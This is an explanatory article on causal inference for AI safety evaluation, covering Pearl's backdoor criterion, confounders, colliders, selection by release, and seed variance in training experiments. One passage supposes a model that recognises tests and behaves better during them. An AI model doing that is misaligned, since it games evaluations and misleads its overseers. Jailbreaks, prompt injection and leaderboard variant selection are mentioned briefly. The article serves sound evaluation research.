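# Did the safety measure cause the drop in harmful outputs? Using Pearl's backdoor and front-door criteria to judge comparisons of AI models

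## What does it mean to say that a safety measure caused the drop?

Causal inference is the part of statistics that studies what happens to an outcome when someone changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995), the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to draw causal assumptions as a diagram of arrows and use it to determine whether the available data can reveal an effect. Epidemiologists and social scientists now use these diagrams widely. The same method applies to safety measures in AI systems. Here, a safety measure is safety training, filtering of the training data, a filter on the model's outputs, or anything else a developer adds to make harmful responses rarer.

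In a hypothetical example, a developer retrains its chat model with an extra stage of safety training, newer training data and twice the compute. The team also replaces a third of its test prompts because the old ones have become too easy. The share of harmful responses falls from 6% to 3%, but the drop alone does not show which of these changes caused it.

Real releases look much like this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes Astra as far more resistant than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. OpenAI credits new robustness training. But according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the alignment work on Astra ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of responses during reinforcement learning, and the company reported the results on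 a new suite of alignment tests. The system card lists older models' scores beside Astra's, and OpenAI warns against comparing the scores in this card with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. Other developers also revise their tests. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the company extended its single-turn tests to more policy areas and refreshed a small subset of the prompts between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. In 2026 Anthropic updated its tests on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5. Developers have good reason to replace stale tests, but each replacement adds another possible explanation for a better score.

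### The effect and the observed difference

Let X = 1 for a model with the safety measure and X = 0 for a model without it, and let Y be the harmful-output rate, the share of responses that are harmful in the setting one cares about. The causal effect of the measure is

E(Y | do(X = 1)) − E(Y | do(X = 0))

where E stands for an average and do(X = 1) means that someone sets X to 1, regardless of what would otherwise have decided it. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, gives this operation an exact form. Write each variable as a function of its direct causes, with a term u for everything left out. If D is the mix of training data, a small model of the problem might be:

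D = f(u₁)
X = g(D, u₂)
Y = h(X, D, u₃)

The middle line describes what determines whether the developer uses the measure. The intervention do(X = 1) replaces that line with X = 1 and leaves the other two unchanged, and do(X = 0) replaces it with X = 0. The measure's average effect is the average of Y under do(X = 1) minus the average of Y under do(X = 0). This definition makes sense even if we know nothing about the functions f, g and h.

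The observed difference is another quantity:

E(Y | X = 1) − E(Y | X = 0)

This compares models that got the measure with models that didn't. The middle line still applies, so whatever led the developer to use the measure can still affect the comparison.

One of the two quantities can be zero when the other is not. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) describes an invented population of twenty relatives of Zeus and states whether each would die with a heart transplant and without one. Ten would die if all twenty got a transplant, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. But seven of the thirteen who actually got a transplant died (54%), compared with three of the seven who did not (43%). Transplants appear to increase the risk of death in these data, as they would if surgeons tended to operate on sicker patients.

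With AI models, the error can easily make a safety measure look better than it is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer makes ten training runs, five on a clean data mix and five on a rough one. The clean runs produce models with a harmful-output rate of 2%, the rough runs produce models with a rate of 10%, and an extra stage of safety training doesn't change either rate. The team adds that stage to four of the clean runs and one of the rough ones. Models with the measure then average 3.6% and models without it average 8.4%. The observed difference is a drop of 4.8 percentage points, even though the measure has no effect. Adding a thousand more runs chosen in the same way would not change the gap.

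### Unit, alternative and population

"The measure reduced harmful outputs" is an incomplete claim because it doesn't say what the measure is being compared with. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, points out that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The alternative to a stage of safety training could be no such stage, last year's version of it, or the same compute used for ordinary fine-tuning, and each choice gives a different effect. OpenAI describes Astra's training against prompt injection (malicious instructions placed where the model will read them) as further scaling up an existing approach, so the natural alternative is less of the same training. *Causal Inference* gives the example of aspirin, whose effect has no meaning until one specifies the contrast, such as 150 mg by mouth every day for a stated length of time versus no aspirin.

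The measure may also come in several versions. In the textbook's example, Zeus would survive a transplant by one surgeon but die after a transplant by another, so "the effect of a transplant" on him has no single value. The effect of "safety training" may also have no single value, because two training stages with that name can use different example data and different graders.

The unit is the thing that either gets the measure or does not. For safety training, the unit is a training run, because the whole model gets the training at once. A before-and-after comparison therefore has one unit with the measure and one without, even if the team grades a million responses from each. For an output filter, the unit can be a single prompt and its response. In a study of usage logs, it may be a user request, which goes to one model or another.

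The choice matters because nobody can observe the same unit both with and without the treatment, which Holland calls the fundamental problem of causal inference. Sometimes an assumption of stability gets around this. Holland's example is a light switch, which one can flick on and off with some confidence that nothing else in the room has changed. An output filter is close to that, because an engineer can pass the same stored response through the system with the filter on and then off. A training run is more like Holland's fourth grader, who spends the year on one of two arithmetic programmes and cannot go back and take the other instead. For such units, one can only estimate an average effect from different units. A model may also give a harmful answer to a prompt on one try and a harmless answer on the next, so the outcome for a prompt is a probability, which the definition of an average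 effect can accommodate.

Finally, a causal claim needs to specify the population of prompts it covers. OpenAI built one of Astra's main safety benchmarks from conversations in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and it states that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. A measure could have a large effect on such prompts but little effect on ordinary requests, where there may be few harmful outputs left to prevent.

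A ratio alone doesn't show how large the absolute change is. OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks. How much misaligned behaviour that removes depends on how common it was to begin with. *Causal Inference* describes a disease that strikes three people in a million with a treatment and one in a million without it, so the risk ratio is 3 but the risk difference is only 0.000002. An average can also conceal effects that run in opposite directions. Of Zeus's twenty relatives, the transplant would save six and kill six, so its average effect is zero. A safety measure could likewise make a model better on weapons questions and worse on self-harm, with no change on average.

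A complete claim is therefore rather long. It might read: adding this stage of training to a run, in place of the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, lowers the harmful-output rate on English-language user requests by two percentage points on average. (The figure is invented.)

### How to read a causal graph

A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable it may directly affect. It contains no loops, so following the arrows never leads back to the start. A path is any unbroken series of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Some paths pass association, meaning that the value at one end helps predict the value at the other. Whether a path passes association depends on its middle nodes, which come in three kinds.

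In a chain, the arrows run in one direction:

safety training → readiness to refuse → harmful outputs

The training makes the model more likely to refuse, and refusals keep harmful text out of its responses. The tendency to refuse is a mediator, a variable through which the measure works. This chain creates an association between the training and harmful outputs. Comparing only models that are equally likely to refuse removes the part of the association that comes through refusals. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, gives a medical parallel. Exercise lowers cholesterol, which lowers the risk of a heart attack, so a study that holds cholesterol fixed will underestimate the benefit of exercise.

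In a fork, a common cause sits in the middle:

coding score ← model size → accuracy of refusals

Suppose larger models write better code and also judge more accurately which requests to refuse. Coding score and refusal accuracy will then rise together across models, although neither affects the other. Association also passes along a fork like this one, where two variables share a cause, but it disappears among models of the same size. When the two variables are the safety measure and the outcome, their common cause is a confounder.

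In a collider, two arrows meet:

usefulness → release ← safety

Suppose that usefulness and safety are unrelated across a developer's candidate models, and that the developer releases the candidates whose combined score is high enough. Usefulness then predicts safety among the released models, though not among all candidates, because a released model with poor usefulness must have had good safety. An analyst who looks only at released models will find a trade-off that the selection created. Pearl gives the example of two independent coin flips. Once we learn that at least one coin landed tails, the flips are no longer independent, because if one is heads, the other must be tails. Glymour describes the same error in early COVID-19 studies that relied on people who had been tested, a group with many healthcare workers and many severe cases. In those samples, working in healthcare appeared to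 protect against severe illness.

A collider behaves in the opposite way to a chain or a fork. It blocks association when left alone and lets it through when an analyst selects on it or adjusts for it (compares cases within its levels). Selecting on or adjusting for a variable downstream of the collider can also let association through. If release leads to downloads, an analyst who studies only widely downloaded models has partly selected on release.

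Pearl's definition of blocking puts these rules together. A set of variables blocks a path if at least one of two conditions holds:

- the path has a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in the set;
- the path has a collider that is outside the set, and so are all the variables downstream of that collider.

One such point is enough to block a path. If the set blocks every path between two variables, the graph implies that they are unrelated once we adjust for the set.

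### The base graph

For the retrained chat model at the start, write D for the data mix, C for compute, P for the set of test prompts and G for the grader, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful. Each case is one training run. The arrows are:

D → X and D → Y
C → X and C → Y
X → Y
Y → Y*, P → Y* and G → Y*

The data mix affects the outcome because a model can repeat harmful material it has learned. It can also affect whether the team uses the measure, because a team that adds a lot of data on computer intrusion may decide that the model needs a new stage of safety training. Compute changes what a model can do, including harmful things, and a large budget leaves room for extra safety work.

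Y* is the measured rate, the share of responses that a particular grader marks as harmful on a particular set of prompts. Every published score is a Y*, but people usually want to make claims about Y, and either can change without the other. In September 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, after finding a misconfiguration in the earlier runs. The measured result changed, but the model did not. OpenAI also runs its challenging-prompt benchmarks without the system-level safeguards used in production. This is a sensible way to study the model alone, but the resulting Y* does not reflect the benefit of an output filter.

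An arrow in the graph only allows for an effect, which may be tiny, whereas a missing arrow rules out a direct effect. As Pearl stresses, the substantive assumptions therefore lie in the missing arrows. The base graph has no arrow from X to P or to G, which encodes the assumption that the developer did not change the prompts or the grader because of the measure. It also has no arrow straight from X to Y*, so the measure can improve the score only by improving behaviour in the setting of interest. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them would violate that assumption. Finally, the graph includes no common cause of X and Y besides data mix and compute, although a change of staff could easily be one.

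A missing arrow also represents the assumption that one variable does not directly affect another when the unit is a user request. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) uses a graph to compare language models from usage data. In this graph, an unobserved state of the user affects both the choice of model and the outcome, but there is no direct arrow from that state to the generated text, once the context and the model are given. The paper justifies this for stateless systems because their output depends on the input and chance, not on who is asking. If a model had a memory of the user's earlier conversations, the graph would need that arrow.

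Data can contradict some of these assumptions. In the base graph, every path between X and P has a collider at Y*, so the prompt set should be unrelated to whether the measure is present. A developer can check this in its own records. The assumption fails for the scores first published for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, because the prompts changed with the model. But without an experiment, no amount of data can show that an unmeasured common cause is absent, and as *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* notes, the relationships in a dataset usually fit more than one graph. Choosing between those graphs requires knowledge of how the developer built and tested the models.

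Apart from the arrow X → Y, two paths connect the measure to the outcome without passing through Y*: X ← D → Y and X ← C → Y. Pearl called such paths "back-door" paths because they enter X through an arrow that points at it. They are unrelated to backdoors in computer security, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. Both paths are forks and stay open unless the comparison adjusts for data mix (D) and compute (C). Without that adjustment, the observed difference in Y mixes the effect of the safety training with the effects of newer data and more compute.

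## What does the backdoor criterion require, and how is the adjustment done?

With records of enough training runs, an analyst can close both backdoor paths in the base graph by comparing runs that share the same data mix and the same compute. Larger graphs have more paths, and closing one can open another, so the analyst needs a general rule for choosing what to hold fixed. Pearl supplied one in 1995. A set of variables Z satisfies the backdoor criterion for the effect of X on Y if two conditions hold:

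- no variable in Z is a descendant of X, which means that following the arrows from X never leads to a variable in Z;
- Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

The set {D, C}, data mix and compute, meets both conditions in the base graph. The set {D} alone doesn't, because the path X ← C → Y stays open. Adding the test prompts P to {D, C} would be harmless but wouldn't help. Adding the measured rate Y* would violate the first condition, because the safety measure affects Y*.

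The definition uses the arrows in the causal diagram, not correlations. Researchers used to look for confounders by checking which variables are associated with both the treatment and the outcome, and many still do. But as Pearl pointed out in 2009, a mediator is also associated with both, so only the arrows can distinguish it from a confounder.

### The adjustment formula

If Z satisfies the criterion, the effect of X on Y is identified, and Pearl's theorem gives its value:

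P(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | x, z) P(z)

To use the formula, we find how often the outcome y occurs among the cases with X = x at each level of Z. We then average these rates, weighting each level by its share of all cases, including those with and without the measure. To get an average outcome instead of a probability, we replace P(y | x, z) with E(Y | x, z).

The derivation is short when the data mix D is the only confounder. The graph is then D → X, D → Y and X → Y, and the joint probability of the three variables is a product with one factor for each:

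P(d, x, y) = P(d) P(x | d) P(y | x, d)

The middle factor describes how the data mix influences the decision to use the measure. Since do(x) replaces that part of the model, the factor drops out. What remains is

P(d, y | do(x)) = P(d) P(y | x, d)

and summing over d gives the adjustment formula. Ordinary conditioning gives something that looks much the same:

P(y | x) = Σd P(y | x, d) P(d | x)

The raw and adjusted comparisons differ only in how they weight each data mix. The raw comparison weights each mix by how common it is within each group, models that got the measure and models that did not. The adjusted comparison uses the same weights for both groups.

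For a general set Z, each of the two conditions justifies one step. Nothing in Z is downstream of X, so setting X does not change Z, and P(z | do(x)) = P(z). Z also blocks all the backdoor paths, so within a level of Z, the distribution of Y is the same whether someone set X to x or observed that value, and P(y | do(x), z) = P(y | x, z). Multiplying the two probabilities and summing over z gives the adjustment formula again.

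### An example with 200 models

Suppose a group of developers has 200 models. Half were trained on curated data, with harmful material removed, and half on uncurated data. Some models in each half also had safety training. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Training data | Safety training | Models | Harmful-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | Yes | 80 | 4% |
| Curated | No | 20 | 6% |
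| Uncurated | Yes | 20 | 18% |
| Uncurated | No | 80 | 20% |

The raw rate for models with safety training is (80 × 4% + 20 × 18%) / 100 = 6.8%. For models without it, the raw rate is (20 × 6% + 80 × 20%) / 100 = 17.2%. Safety training therefore appears to cut the rate of harmful outputs by 10.4 percentage points.

Within each kind of data the gap is only 2 points. To adjust, give each kind its share of all 200 models, which is one half:

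- with safety training: 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 18% = 11%
- without safety training: 0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 20% = 13%

If data curation is the only confounder, safety training lowers the rate of harmful outputs by 2 points, and the other 8.4 points of the gap between the groups come from the difference in data curation. Curated models make up 80% of the safety-trained group and 20% of the rest, a difference of 60 percentage points. In both groups, uncurated models have rates 14 points higher than curated models, and 0.6 × 14 = 8.4.

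A confounder this strong can even reverse the sign of the apparent effect. Suppose that safety training instead raises the rate by 2 points in the same 200 models, from 4% to 6% on curated data and from 18% to 20% on uncurated data. The raw rates are then 8.8% with the training and 15.2% without it. The training raises the rate in both groups but appears to lower it overall, which statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

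The effect was the same for both kinds of data here, so the weights didn't change the final difference, but they usually do. If training removed 2 points on curated data and 6 on uncurated data, the average effect would be 4 points across these 200 models, but only 2.4 points in a population where nine models in ten had curated data. A single regression coefficient may not equal either figure. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2022) notes that the coefficient equals the average effect if the relationships are linear, and recommends returning to the full formula otherwise.

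In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found gaps of this kind between real models. They studied the use of knowledge about an evaluation's tasks during training, which is different from training on the test questions themselves. They divided 56 language models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. At equal pretraining compute, they found that the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Someone who adjusted for compute alone would have concluded that newer models make better use of it. But when the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same amount of task-specific data before testing, they found that old and new models followed the same relationship between compute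 and score.

They equalised the second confounder by intervening on the models, which is stronger than sorting existing models into groups. Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) also intervened in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*. To study how much data a model needs to learn a task, they generated training text from artificial languages and controlled how often a given property occurred. Analyses that relied on correlations without this control reached incorrect conclusions because other features of the text acted as confounders.

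### Overlap

The adjustment formula needs a value for P(y | x, z) at every level of Z, both with and without the measure. If one of the four rows in the table had no models, there would be nothing to put in its place. Guo, Lundborg and Zhao (2022), in *Confounder Selection*, state the requirement as an inequality. With X for the measure and Z for the adjustment set, it is

0 < P(X = 1 | Z) < 1

The overlap condition, also known as positivity, requires that cases at every level of Z that occurs have some chance of getting the measure and some chance of going without it.

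An equivalent way to adjust is to weight each model by one divided by the probability of the treatment it got, given its data. A safety-trained model with curated data gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and one with uncurated data gets 1/0.2 = 5. The 80 models of the first kind now count as 100, the 20 of the second kind also count as 100, and their weighted average is 11%, as before. When overlap is weak, some weights become very large. If only one of the 100 uncurated models had safety training, it would get a weight of 100 and account for half of the total weight in the average. If none had safety training, calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero.

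Overlap can fail in two ways, according to Bulbulia's *Methods in Causal Inference Part 1*. A combination may be possible but happen to be missing from the data, or it may be impossible. If no developer in the sample happened to leave a curated model without safety training, collecting more models could fill the gap. If company policy requires safety training for every model above a certain size, collecting more of that company's models will not turn up a large one without it. An analyst can find the first kind of gap by counting cases.

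There are two common responses to a gap, and each has a drawback. Researchers can drop the levels where overlap fails, but then the result applies only to the remaining models. Or they can fit a regression that fills the empty cell by extending the pattern in the others. In the table, someone who lacked the 20 curated models without safety training could assume that safety training has the same effect on both kinds of data and fill in 6%. That is correct only because we made the effect constant in this invented example.

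Each variable added to Z makes overlap harder. Ten yes-or-no variables divide the data into 1,024 cells, and 200 models would leave most of them empty. The problem is worse for the hypothetical developer from the previous section, whose two models differ in safety training, data and compute, so no level of Z contains both.

### Why not adjust for everything?

Adjusting for every variable in the records is wrong, even with unlimited data, because holding some of them fixed creates bias.

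Suppose first that safety training works entirely through a mediator: it makes models readier to refuse. In these invented data, half of the models have the safety training. Of these trained models, 80% refuse readily, compared with 30% of the untrained ones. The harmful-output rate is 3% for models that refuse readily and 13% for the others. Trained models therefore average 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 13% = 5%, and untrained ones average 0.3 × 3% + 0.7 × 13% = 10%. Since there is no confounder in this example, the effect of training is a drop of 5 percentage points.

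If the analyst now adjusts for readiness to refuse, the training seems to do nothing, because the adjustment holds fixed what the training changes. Among models that refuse readily, the rate is 3% with or without the training, and among the rest it is 13% either way. Since 55% of all models refuse readily, the formula gives 0.55 × 3% + 0.45 × 13% = 7.5% both with and without the training. If the training also worked in some other way, adjustment would remove only the part of the effect that passes through refusals.

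Adjusting for a variable that the mediator affects causes a weaker form of the same bias. For example, a developer may want to compare "equally helpful" models and measure helpfulness by how seldom a model refuses harmless requests. That score depends partly on the mediator, readiness to refuse, so matching models on the score partly holds the mediator fixed. Cinelli and colleagues show that adjusting for such a variable biases the estimate of the total effect.

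Estimating the direct effect of safety training, meaning its effect other than through refusals, requires a further assumption that the mediator (refusals) and the outcome have no unmeasured common cause. Cinelli and colleagues show what can go wrong without this assumption, using an example from epidemiology. Babies of mothers who smoke die more often than other babies, yet among babies of low birth weight the pattern reverses. A plausible explanation is that a low-weight baby whose mother doesn't smoke must be small for some other reason, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and these causes may be more dangerous. Birth weight is a mediator between smoking and death, and also a collider between smoking and the other causes. Similarly, if a safety-trained model still rarely refuses, perhaps a large amount of harmful material in its data has counteracted the training. A comparison among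 models that rarely refuse could then make safety training look harmful.

The rule against adjusting for descendants of the treatment is a little stricter than necessary. Shpitser, VanderWeele and Robins (2012), in *On the Validity of Covariate Adjustment for Estimating Causal Effects*, consider a drug, its outcome and long-term alcohol abuse, where the analyst doesn't know whether the abuse began before or after the drug was taken. If it began before, it is a confounder and requires adjustment. If it began after, it is a descendant of the treatment, but the outcome comes too soon for the alcohol to affect it, so adjusting does no harm. Adjustment therefore gives the right answer in both cases, even though it breaks Pearl's first condition in the second. They replace that condition with a narrower one which, for a single treatment, rules out only the variables that lie on a causal path from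 X to Y and everything downstream of them. The set must still block every non-causal path. They prove that if a set fails this test, adjusting for it gives a wrong answer in some model with the same graph.

### Selection by release

Because release is a collider, an analyst who looks only at released models can credit a safety measure with an effect that it doesn't have. Suppose that developers release a model if it is safety-trained or highly capable, and keep it private otherwise. Half of all models are safety-trained and half are highly capable, and the two traits are independent. Capable models have a harmful-output rate of 12% and the others have a rate of 6%, whatever their training. (These numbers are invented too.) The graph is

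safety training → release ← capability → harmful outputs

with no arrow from safety training to harmful outputs. Across all models, the rate is 9% with the training and 9% without it. Among released models, half of the safety-trained ones are capable, so their average is still 9%. But every released model without safety training is highly capable, since it would otherwise have stayed private, and those models average 12%. The training appears to remove 3 points when it does nothing.

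The direction of the error depends on how capability affects the rate of harmful outputs. If capable models had the 6% rate and the others the 12% rate, released models would average 9% with safety training and 6% without, so the training would seem to increase harmful outputs.

Pearl's first condition rules out adjusting for release, because release is a descendant of safety training. The second condition doesn't cover the path through release, because that path starts with an arrow out of X and so is not a backdoor path. Measuring capability partly helps. Among capable released models, the rate is 12% with or without the training, which is correct. The less capable released models are all safety-trained, so the public record has no untrained ones to compare them with.

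Developers also select models on the test score itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes between pairs of answers, where a few companies could test several variants privately and publish only the best. In the paper's simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing, and a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one that had a single entry. Before one release, Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a platform of this kind. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses that number as a reference and shows that the inflation depends on how similar the variants are, since picking the best of several identical results doesn't raise the score. In its scenarios, 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent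 ones.

A safety comparison can go wrong in the same way. A team might try twenty versions of a new training stage, publish the one with the lowest measured rate of harmful outputs, and compare it with an old model that had only one version. Some of the drop would be luck, even if all twenty versions were equally good. The team can correct for this by measuring the chosen version again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

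### Variables fixed before the measure

The statistician Donald Rubin defended roughly the view that it is fine to adjust for any variable that precedes the treatment, which here is the safety measure, and that only later variables are a danger. As Guo and colleagues recount, the argument is that an observational study should imitate a randomised experiment, and random assignment balances all the variables that precede the treatment, including those nobody measured.

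But a variable can precede the measure and still be a collider. Suppose that some base models get an outside review before the team decides about safety training. Cautious teams tend to commission reviews, and they also tend to use safety training. Visible flaws in the base model also lead to reviews, and they lead to harmful outputs later. The review itself changes nothing:

safety training ← caution → review ← flaws → harmful outputs

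This is a backdoor path, but the collider at the review blocks it. The empty set therefore satisfies the criterion, and the raw comparison is correct. If the analyst compares only reviewed models, the path opens. A reviewed model from a careless team probably had visible flaws, since otherwise nobody would have asked for the review. Among reviewed models, safety training will therefore be associated with fewer flaws and fewer harmful outputs, even if the training has no effect. Statisticians call this M-bias, after the shape of the graph when the two hidden causes are drawn at the top.

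Now suppose developers fix some of the problems that reviewers find, which adds an arrow from review to harmful outputs. This opens the path safety training ← caution → review → harmful outputs. Adjusting for the review closes that path but opens the other one. If caution and flaws are both unmeasured, neither the raw nor the adjusted comparison gives the effect, and Cinelli and colleagues show that you can't tell from the graph alone which is less biased. Measuring the team's caution and adjusting for it would solve the problem, because caution lies on both paths.

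Adjusting for another kind of early variable can make an existing bias larger. Suppose a team adds safety training only when a certain engineer has a free week, and the engineer's calendar has no other influence on the model. The calendar isn't a confounder, but if a real confounder remains unmeasured, adjusting for the calendar increases the bias. Comparing runs with the same calendar removes harmless variation in which runs got the training, so more of the remaining variation comes from the confounder. Cinelli and colleagues show that in a linear model the bias grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r² is the share of the variation in the treatment that the added variable accounts for. If the calendar accounts for half of the variation, the bias doubles.

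Selecting control variables automatically has the same problems. *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021) gives several graphs in which controlling for a variable creates bias instead of reducing it, including one where unobserved causes make the variable a collider.

An analyst without a full graph can use a rule by VanderWeele and Shpitser, described by Guo and colleagues, and adjust for each measured variable that precedes the treatment and causes the treatment, the outcome, or both. If any subset of the measured early variables is sufficient to remove confounding, the set chosen by this rule is too, unless some effects happen to cancel exactly. In the first review example, the rule would leave the review out because it causes neither safety training nor harmful outputs. VanderWeele later amended the rule to leave out variables like the engineer's calendar and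 to add stand-ins for unmeasured confounders. If no subset is sufficient, the guarantee fails, and the rule can leave more bias than adjusting for every early variable would.

### Choosing among valid sets

A graph may allow several adjustment sets, one, or none. Suppose that compute does not affect the use of safety training directly, and that both depend on the company's budget:

safety training ← safety staff ← budget → compute → harmful outputs

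Adjusting for any one of the three middle variables blocks this path. The budget may be confidential and staff numbers may be hard to reconstruct, but compute is in the training log, so the analyst can adjust for compute without knowing the other two. Pearl listed this freedom to reduce measurement costs among the advantages of the criterion. If the data mix is also a confounder, the analyst has to adjust for it as well.

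The choice of adjustment variables also affects precision. Cinelli and colleagues recommend variables close to the outcome over variables close to the treatment. Compute explains some of the variation in harmful outputs, so holding it fixed makes the comparison less noisy. Staff numbers mainly explain whether the measure was used, so holding them fixed leaves fewer useful comparisons between models with and without it. Adjusting for all three variables would be valid, but overlap would be poorer and the estimate probably less precise than with compute alone.

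Sometimes a variable is necessary but not enough. Suppose that the team looks at a base model's capability score K before it decides on safety training, and that capability also affects harmful outputs. The score depends on the data mix and on compute. The data mix also influences the decision directly, and compute also influences harmful outputs directly:

K → X and K → Y
D → K and D → X
C → K and C → Y
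X → Y

The analyst must adjust for K to block X ← K → Y. But K is a collider on the path X ← D → K ← C → Y, so adjusting for K opens that path. Also adjusting for either the data mix (D) or compute (C) blocks it, so {K, D} and {K, C} are each sufficient. The set {D, C} is not sufficient, because it leaves X ← K → Y open. Pearl's 2009 survey contains a graph with this structure. Compute is one number and a data mix is hard to summarise, so {K, C} will often be easier to adjust for.

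Pearl shows that adjusting for all the direct causes of X is always sufficient if data on them are available, however complicated the rest of the graph is. In the last example, these causes are K and D. For a developer, the direct causes of X are whatever actually decided whether a run got the safety measure. A team that writes down all its reasons before each run has recorded a valid adjustment set without drawing the rest of the graph. Overlap must still hold, and it fails if the recorded reasons completely determine the decision.

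Cinelli and colleagues list several free programs, including dagitty, that take a graph and return the valid adjustment sets. Language models can also propose sets, though less reliably. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) compares ways to choose among a model's repeated answers. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, the answers varied so widely that no single set won a plurality. Checking each proposal against the backdoor criterion avoids that problem, because a set's validity doesn't depend on how many votes it gets. The grader released with one existing benchmark did not enforce the rule against descendants, so the study applied a stricter check. The paper also points out that an ordinary graph algorithm can solve the whole task once the graph is given.

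For some graphs, the algorithm finds no valid adjustment set among the recorded variables, usually because nobody recorded a common cause of the safety measure and the outcome. Backdoor adjustment then cannot identify the effect, but Pearl's front-door criterion sometimes can, by using a mediator.

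## Does training the same model with and without the measure settle the question?

A developer that can pay for extra training runs may not need the backdoor or front-door criterion, because it can train the same model once with the safety measure and once without, keeping everything else the same.

In the base graph, arrows run from the data mix (D) and compute (C) into the measure (X), because both influence the team's decision to use it. In a controlled pair of runs the experimenter makes that decision, and those arrows disappear:

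D → Y
C → Y
X → Y

No arrow points into X, so there is no backdoor path, and the empty set satisfies the backdoor criterion. P(y | do(x)) therefore equals P(y | x) without adjustment, and the observed difference is the effect of X, apart from chance.

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, define the same effect for one particular training recipe, written ψ, which covers everything about training that a developer can control:

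τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where a is the change, y is the outcome and ∅ stands for the unchanged recipe. In another recipe, the same measure can have a different effect.

An arrow into X can return if the team treats the two runs differently. Suppose it trains the model without the measure first, finds a bug in the code that loads the data, and fixes it before training the other model. The order of the runs now affects both X and Y:

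X ← order of the runs → bug fix → Y

Starting both runs from the same version of the code prevents this. The team also has to report every run it started. If it restarts runs that are going badly, but only when they include the measure, it has selected on the outcome.

### Variation between runs

Two runs of the same recipe don't produce the same model. Training software uses a number called the random seed to make random choices, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the training examples. If e₁ is the effect of these choices on the result of the run with the measure, and e₀ is their effect on the result of the run without it, then the observed difference is τ + e₁ − e₀, where τ is the effect of the measure.

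With only one run of each kind, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance, because we can't see how much the results vary between seeds. Suppose, for illustration, that harmful-output rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and a measure that does nothing would appear to cut the rate by 2 points or more about one time in thirteen. With five runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 0.6 points, and a drop that large would appear by chance less than one time in a thousand.

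Grading more responses doesn't help, because the unit of analysis is the training run. Using the same seed for both runs helps less than one might expect, because their weights begin to diverge as soon as they train on different text.

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained each of four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters in two ways, either for helpfulness only or for safety first and then for helpfulness. Plaut tested the models as agents, which act through tools, on 144 simulated tasks and repeated the whole experiment with three seeds. In one task, a user with a full disk asks the agent to delete as many files as possible, and the agent should infer that it must keep important files. A separate model scored the safety of the agents' actions from 0 to 3. On average, 84% of the gain from safety training, measured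 against models trained for helpfulness only, survived the helpfulness training.

The seed in this experiment also determined which 72 tasks were used for training and which 72 for testing. The spread between seeds therefore combines random variation from training with variation from the choice of tasks, and three seeds give only a rough idea of either. The helpfulness stage also penalised departures from its starting model, which for half of the comparison was the safety-trained model. Plaut did this to imitate the usual case of a developer starting from a model that already behaves safely. The 84% thus applies to training with such a penalty, and a looser penalty might preserve less.

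### An experiment with filtered training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with and without text on dual-use biology, which is useful for both medicine and weapons. Every model had the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in what the researchers call the annealing stage, contained more scientific papers and examples of instructions.

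The filter works in up to two steps. First, a program flags any document containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had extracted from papers on hazardous topics. A small classifier can then check the flagged documents and clear the harmless ones. The strong filter skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in the annealing stage. The weak filter does the same in the first stage but uses the classifier in the annealing stage, where it removed 4.96%.

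The main outcome was the score on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons. Many of the answers can be guessed from the options, and always picking the longest one would get 46% right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version that doesn't present the options side by side and instead checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% in both versions.

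| Training data | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options not shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

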